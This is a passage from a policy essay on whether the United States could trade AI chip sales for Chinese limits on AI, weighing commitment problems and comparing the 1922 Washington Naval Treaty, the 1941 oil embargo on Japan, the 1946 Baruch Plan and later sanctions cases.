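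Congress could also make relief more believable by voting for an exception that allows chip sales while China keeps to an agreement on AI, since a later president could not easily cancel the exception alone. Such a vote would be difficult to win after the Nvidia scandal, but China would value it more than friendly summits.

### Why a promise may not survive a longer lead

Even a promise that Congress endorsed could lose its force if the balance of power changed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest identify two difficulties the United States would face in convincing other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival.

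One is the power shift, a form of the commitment problem that Ana and Ben faced. Suppose breaking a promise to China would cost the United States $100 billion in lost trade and reputation today and gain it $50 billion, so it should keep its word. If AI then made the American economy far larger and China far easier to coerce, the gain might rise to $1 trillion, far more than the $100 billion loss. Other countries normally punish a government that breaks its word by refusing to deal with it later, but a government with such an advantage might not need them.

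Patell and Guest call the other difficulty the type shift. The people who make a promise may mean it, but others will replace them, and power may change the ones who stay. China could trust Trump completely and still worry about the president who takes office in 2029.

Expensive gestures don't solve either problem. If the United States destroyed $50 billion of its own chips to show that it meant well, China would learn nothing about whether the US government was peaceful or planned to dominate China. A peaceful government might do this to avoid a preventive war. A government that planned to dominate China would have even more reason to do it, since avoiding the war would give it time to win.

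A promise to keep supplying chips is less demanding for the United States than a promise to use overwhelming power with restraint, but the United States could break either one after China had limited its AI in return. The further ahead the United States got, the less it would need China's cooperation and the more easily it could stop the chip deliveries.

Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements where a government puts up something valuable that it loses if it breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep a large number of its own AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the network. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitments. They admit that nobody has tried this, that the right amount is hard to choose, and that a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back by force. An American president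 would also find the arrangement very hard to defend.

They also argue that a commitment need only last until the strategic situation changes, perhaps because the other country has caught up. That makes the chip problem easier, because China would not need a permanent promise of American chips if it expected its own industry to replace them in the early 2030s.

### What a believable offer would need

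Washington would first have to say what it wanted in return. Joint testing is the obvious place to start, because China has already mentioned it. The United States could ask for American experts to take part in tests of Chinese models for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and to see the results. It would presumably have to let Chinese experts test American models too. A request for "cooperation on AI safety" would be too vague, because the two sides could argue for years about whether China had met it.

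Small steps would reduce the need for trust because neither side would risk much at a time. Suppose the United States licensed 200,000 H200s for every three months in which the tests went ahead. Each batch would add about 7% to the 2.8 million H100 equivalents China was estimated to have, so the United States would lose little if China took a batch and then stopped the tests. China would keep the chips it had if the United States stopped the licences, and could stop the tests in response. The steps could get larger as the two sides moved on to limits on training, which are harder to verify.

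Such an offer would have to be separate from the trade truce, or a dispute over farm goods could end it. It should also run for several years, with only a few permitted grounds for ending it early, so that a new president could not cancel it at will.

Washington would also have to decide whether to sell the chips, which protects China if the deal breaks down, or rent them, which protects the United States. A mixture might suit both. Another possibility, adapted from Patell and Guest's idea, is a data centre in a third country that Chinese companies could use and neither government could shut down alone. The remote-access rule would require a licence for a large data centre, and the AI Overwatch Act has provisions against remote access, so Congress would probably have to approve this arrangement as well.

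The United States also has to offer goods that China wants. Beijing has mostly declined the H200, and Nvidia has stopped selling it there. China would probably be more interested in Blackwells or in the machines and memory that its chipmakers lack. Supporters of the controls are least willing to give up the machines, and Congress is about to ban Blackwell sales to China. If the ban passes without an exception for an AI agreement, the administration will be left offering the H200.

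## Earlier attempts to fix a gap in power, from 1922, 1941 and 1946

No government has yet traded chips for limits on AI, but the United States has tried before to settle terms with a rival while holding the advantage. In 1922 it persuaded Japan to sign a treaty that kept the Japanese navy smaller than the American one. In 1941 it cut off Japan's oil, and Japan attacked. In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The three cases can be compared by the gap in power, what the weaker country expected to happen to it, what the United States offered, and whether the weaker country agreed, waited or fought.

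### A smaller navy for Japan

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships. In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, half of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, which France and Italy also signed, limited the three countries' capital ships, the largest warships, to a ratio of 5:5:3. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000 tons, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

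Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. So a proud and rising power did agree to an inferior position, which some critics of the chip controls think China would never do.

Japan accepted limits mainly because the gap would probably have grown without a treaty. The United States had a much larger economy and more shipyards, and could have outbuilt Japan for as long as the race lasted. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japanese naval officers at the conference protested vigorously. Tadashi Nakatani, of Teikyo University, writes that Katō overruled them, citing Japan's finances and its need for good relations with the United States.

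The ratio was also less unequal than it sounds, because the American navy had two oceans to cover. If it kept two-fifths of its battleships in the Atlantic, the American and Japanese fleets in the Pacific would be the same size.

In return, Katō also got Article XIX of the treaty, which stopped the United States, Britain and Japan from adding to the fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Without strong bases there, the Americans and British would struggle to fight near Japan in the first months of a war, which left Japan dominant in the western Pacific, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Hughes agreed because he thought Congress would never pay for the bases anyway, so the United States gave up little.

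Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that arms control usually ratifies what states have already decided. If that is right, the 1922 treaty is weaker evidence of American leverage than it looks, because Japan could hardly afford the naval race it gave up, and the United States was unlikely to build the bases it gave up in return.

American codebreakers were also reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to, so he could hold out for that figure without much risk of a breakdown. American negotiators today don't know with the same certainty how long China expects to need to catch up in chips. Compute is also harder to count than battleships.

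Of the three cases, the 1922 treaty best supports Anthropic's view that a country which expects to fall further behind will accept worse terms. But in return for those terms, Hughes scrapped ships, gave up bases and stopped trying to widen the gap. Amodei's plan would limit the speed of AI progress while keeping the chip controls in place, which is more like signing the naval treaty and then cutting off Japan's steel.

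### Why Japan left the treaty

The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and a member that wanted to leave at that point had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934.

By then the officers Katō had overruled, and others who agreed with them, had much more influence. Nakatani writes that they began to challenge the treaty in 1930, when a conference in London extended the limits to smaller warships. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, naval officers murdered the prime minister in 1932, and in 1933 Japan announced it was leaving the League of Nations. In naval talks in 1934, Japan demanded the same limit as the United States and Britain, and both refused.

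The treaty was also becoming less useful to Japan. The United States had let its navy fall well below the total size the treaties allowed, so the real gap between the two navies was smaller than the treaties permitted. In March 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to bring the fleet up to the limit.

Japan built warships quickly once it was free of the limits. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War*, a chapter in a US Army history, that by 1940 Japan had over a million tons of warships and a stronger fleet than the Americans and British together had in the Pacific. Congress then ordered a huge expansion of the American navy, and Japan could expect to fall behind again within a few years.

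A 14-year agreement would easily cover the period that Amodei thinks is critical for AI, but the leaders who sign it may not stay in power that long. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises this worry about the American side, but in the 1930s the weaker side's leaders changed.

### The oil cut-off of 1941

By July 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years. It depended on the United States for 80% of its oil imports, according to Financial History (2020). When Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, within reach of the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, against his navy chief's advice. Japan could no longer pay for oil, and the British and Dutch joined the freeze. The move surprised Tokyo. According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar Japanese account, the government and the military had thought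 the chance of a complete economic break was no better than even.

Japan's leaders expected that waiting would leave them with less oil and a stronger opponent. Admiral Osami Nagano, the head of the naval staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, thought the blockade would cause Japan to collapse within two years. Morton writes that both the army and the navy expected American naval superiority and reinforcements in the Philippines to make their war plan extremely hazardous, or impossible, by March 1942.

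The timetable followed from this. On 6 September a conference in the emperor's presence decided to negotiate while preparing for war. Japan was to be ready by late October, according to *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, a translation in the records of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal (the Japanese account gives early October). If there was no reasonable hope of a deal by early October, the government would decide to go to war. On 24 September the army and navy chiefs asked for a decision by 15 October. The prime minister, Prince Konoye, wanted more time for talks and resigned on 16 October. His successor, General Hideki Tojo, set a new deadline of 25 November and later moved it to the 29th. The fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December sailed on 26 November.

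The oil cut-off did push some Japanese leaders toward concessions, as supporters of a long lead in AI hope such pressure will. Nagano advised the emperor to drop the alliance with Germany and come to terms with the United States. At a meeting of five ministers on 12 October, the foreign minister still thought an agreement was possible, according to the Japanese archive JACAR. Two days later Konoye urged Tojo, then war minister, to "give in for a time".

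The Japanese army would not accept the American terms for oil, however. The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China, and Tojo refused to give up China. Japan's last offer, on 20 November, was to pull out of southern Indochina at once in return for oil and no American interference in China. The Americans considered answering with a temporary arrangement, which their own army and navy wanted because it would give them time to prepare. The Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, protested bitterly, and Roosevelt dropped the idea.

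American codebreakers were again reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and the Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, knew that this was Japan's last offer. In 1921 the same kind of knowledge had helped Hughes because there were terms both sides could accept. In November 1941 there may have been no such terms, apart from a truce of a few months.

Japan could also have done nothing. On 30 November Konoye asked why it couldn't go on with broken economic relations but no war, and Tojo answered that this would lead to "gradual impoverishment". Japan's ambassador in Washington had similarly reported in September that the Americans could achieve the aims of a war without bloodshed by keeping up the economic pressure.

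### How far the cut-off caused the war

According to Brent Lawniczak in the Journal of Advanced Military Studies, most historians think the sanctions led Japan to attack across the Pacific. They disagree about how much the sanctions mattered compared with Japan's own ambitions. Record (2009) takes a fairly typical view in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, calling Japanese aggression in East Asia the root cause of the war but saying that the embargo "provoked rather than cowed" Japan. He thinks the Americans overestimated what economic pressure could do and underestimated the influence of fear and honour. In his view, they were asking Japan to abandon its empire and its claim to be a great power.

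The order of events supports those who see Japan's ambition as the main cause of the war. Japan had made expansion into south-east Asia its official policy in 1936. Admiral Yamamoto began planning the Pearl Harbor attack in January 1941, six months before the oil stopped. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, an imperial conference approved the move into Indochina and resolved not to be deterred by the risk of war with Britain and America.

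But a government can plan for a war that it never starts, and before the freeze Japan hoped to expand by stages and had set no date for fighting the United States. Every deadline that autumn depended partly on how much oil was left. The cut-off therefore seems to explain when Japan attacked better than why it was expanding. Even after the cut-off, Japan didn't have to attack the United States. Morton thinks that doing so may have been its worst mistake, because Roosevelt might have been unable to get a declaration of war from Congress if Japan had seized only the British and Dutch colonies, which had the oil.

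Historians also disagree about why Roosevelt cut off Japan's oil. Trachtenberg thinks he may have expected it to bring the United States indirectly into the war against Germany, while Dan Reiter thinks he meant to deter Japan (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013, *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War*). If Trachtenberg is right, the cut-off is a poor example of failed leverage, since Roosevelt was not mainly seeking concessions. It is still good evidence of how a country behaves when it expects to run out of something it can't do without.

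Lehmann (2009) argues that American policy towards Britain and the Netherlands after the First World War helped make Japan dependent on American oil, so the embargo deliberately exploited a weakness the United States had helped create. People who want to sell China chips to keep it dependent are proposing something similar. Japan's dependence gave Roosevelt a powerful threat, but he could not carry it out without also giving Japan a reason to attack.

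### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The United States was the only country that had atomic bombs or knew how to make them. Baruch proposed to end this monopoly by creating an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material.

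The Soviet Union cared most about the order of the steps. First, the countries would sign a treaty and the authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium. Then it would take over mines and plants and begin inspections. Countries caught cheating would be punished, and the five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape this. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over the remaining secrets only when the whole system was working.

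Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and discuss controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

Each order of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had its bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would have kept those bombs and learned where Soviet uranium was. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Neither side could make a promise that the other would rely on during the transition.

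The Soviet government also had good reason to think it could close the gap by itself. Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, and his spies had given him details of the American design. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946. A few days later the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. As late as 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency had thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

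This resembles the failure in the worked model where the leader expects the rival to take a long time to catch up and the rival expects to do it quickly. The Americans saw Baruch's offer as generous because they expected the advantage they were giving up to last for years, while Stalin saw it as accepting permanent inspection in exchange for something he would soon have anyway.

The 1946 case is evidence against the idea that a large lead wins good terms, since few leads have been larger than a monopoly on atomic bombs. But Stalin might have refused any plan that denied him a bomb, whatever the order of its steps. The American lead was also less useful than it sounds, because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and the Soviet army was in central Europe.

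The United States was the side about to lose its advantage. Some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but Truman never did, and a war probably would not have been quick or easy. So an expected loss of advantage, even a very large one, does not always lead to a preventive attack.

An American offer on AI could easily repeat the Baruch Plan's order of steps. Washington would probably want Chinese data centres inspected first and the chip controls lifted last, once it was satisfied. China would then have to open its data centres while the controls stayed in force. Exchanging chip licences for joint tests in stages would avoid part of the problem.

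### Sanctions in place of war

McCormack and Pascoe argue that sanctions can prevent a war by slowing a shift in power. They support their model with two historical cases in which governments imposed sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. Their argument is the main challenge to the usual lesson of 1941, that economic denial provokes attack.

In the 1980s, the danger was Iran's growing strength. Its defence budget and armed forces had increased dramatically before the sanctions, according to Peace Science Digest. Besides the grounded helicopters, the Digest reports that Iran ended up with only 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before its war with Iraq, and less than a quarter of the aircraft it had planned to get. The sanctions weakened Iran's army but did not lead Iran to attack the countries that imposed them.

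Iran had less reason to attack than Japan did in 1941. The sanctions took away spare parts and new weapons but did not threaten to stop the whole economy. Iran's army was busy with Iraq, and it could seize nothing nearby to replace American helicopter parts, whereas Japan could seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Chip controls on China are more like the sanctions on Iran, because they deny advanced equipment but leave the rest of the economy running.

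The Digest also counted the sanctions imposed on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014 as a success, because they seemed at the time to have kept the conflict from growing. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 overturned that judgement. Lawniczak thinks the sanctions may have encouraged Russia by showing that Europe would not give up Russian oil and gas. In McCormack and Pascoe's terms, they may have been too weak, though that is easy to say with hindsight.

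Lawniczak also cites statistical studies finding that sanctions often precede war, particularly when democracies impose them. This is weak evidence by itself that sanctions cause war, because governments sanction countries they are already quarrelling with, and those are the ones they are most likely to fight.

### How China's position compares

The table puts the same questions to the three cases and to China at the end of 2026.

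| Case | Gap | What the weaker side expected without a deal | What the leader offered | What the weaker side did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922 | 60% of American battleship tonnage | A wider gap | American cuts and limits on Pacific bases | Agreed, and left after 14 years |
| Japan, 1941 | Dependence on foreign oil | Collapse within about two years | Trade, if it left China and Indochina | Attacked |
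| Soviet Union, 1946 | No atomic bombs | Its own bomb within a few years | International control, with American bombs given up last | Refused and built the bomb |
| China, 2026 | A few months in AI models, far more in compute | Probably a narrower gap | Nothing specific on AI in exchange for chips | Is waiting |

China's expectations today look most like the Soviet Union's in 1946. If its leaders think Chinese factories will close the gap, they have little reason to sign a deal or to attack. If the controls worked so well that China gave up hope of catching up, its position would be closer to Japan's, which led to a treaty in 1922 and a war in 1941. In 1922 the United States offered Japan better terms than it could expect without a deal. In 1941 it demanded that Japan surrender an empire, and waiting would have made Japan's position worse.

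The comparison with 1941 is weakest on that last point. Oil can be used only once, and Japan had very little of its own. Its programme to make liquid fuel from coal failed, according to Financial History, so each month of waiting left it with less oil. A chip works for years, and China makes more of its own chips every year. The closest thing to Japan's oil reserves is Huawei's dwindling stockpile of foreign memory chips. Chinese factories, ships and power stations will keep running without that stockpile, so nobody in Beijing has reason to say, as Suzuki did in Tokyo, that the country will collapse within two years.

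Japan also hoped to fight a limited war. Its leaders planned to knock out the American fleet, take the oil, and defend their gains until the United States preferred to negotiate. At the time, the Americans could not yet destroy Japanese cities. A Chinese leader considering an open attack on American AI, including an attack on Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply, would have to reckon with nuclear retaliation. If Fearon is right about deterrence, China also has less to fear from falling behind than Japan did. An attack like Japan's in 1941 is therefore much less likely, though nuclear weapons do less to deter cyberattacks or bans on mineral exports.

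The demands also differ. In 1941 Japan knew what it had to do to get oil but found it intolerable. Washington has not told Beijing what would end the chip controls, and some American officials say nothing would. China therefore has less of an insult to respond to, but Chinese officials who would like a deal have no specific concession to argue for, whereas Konoye had one when he urged Tojo to give way.

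Three famous cases are also a poor sample. Two of them involve Japan, and the first helped cause the second, because resentment of the naval treaty strengthened the officers who later wanted war. People also remember embargoes that ended in war better than those that dragged on. A longer list would include the CoCom controls of the Cold War, which lasted more than 40 years. The Soviet Union neither attacked the West over them nor made large concessions to have them lifted. It bought what it could, stole some of the rest, and stayed behind in computers.
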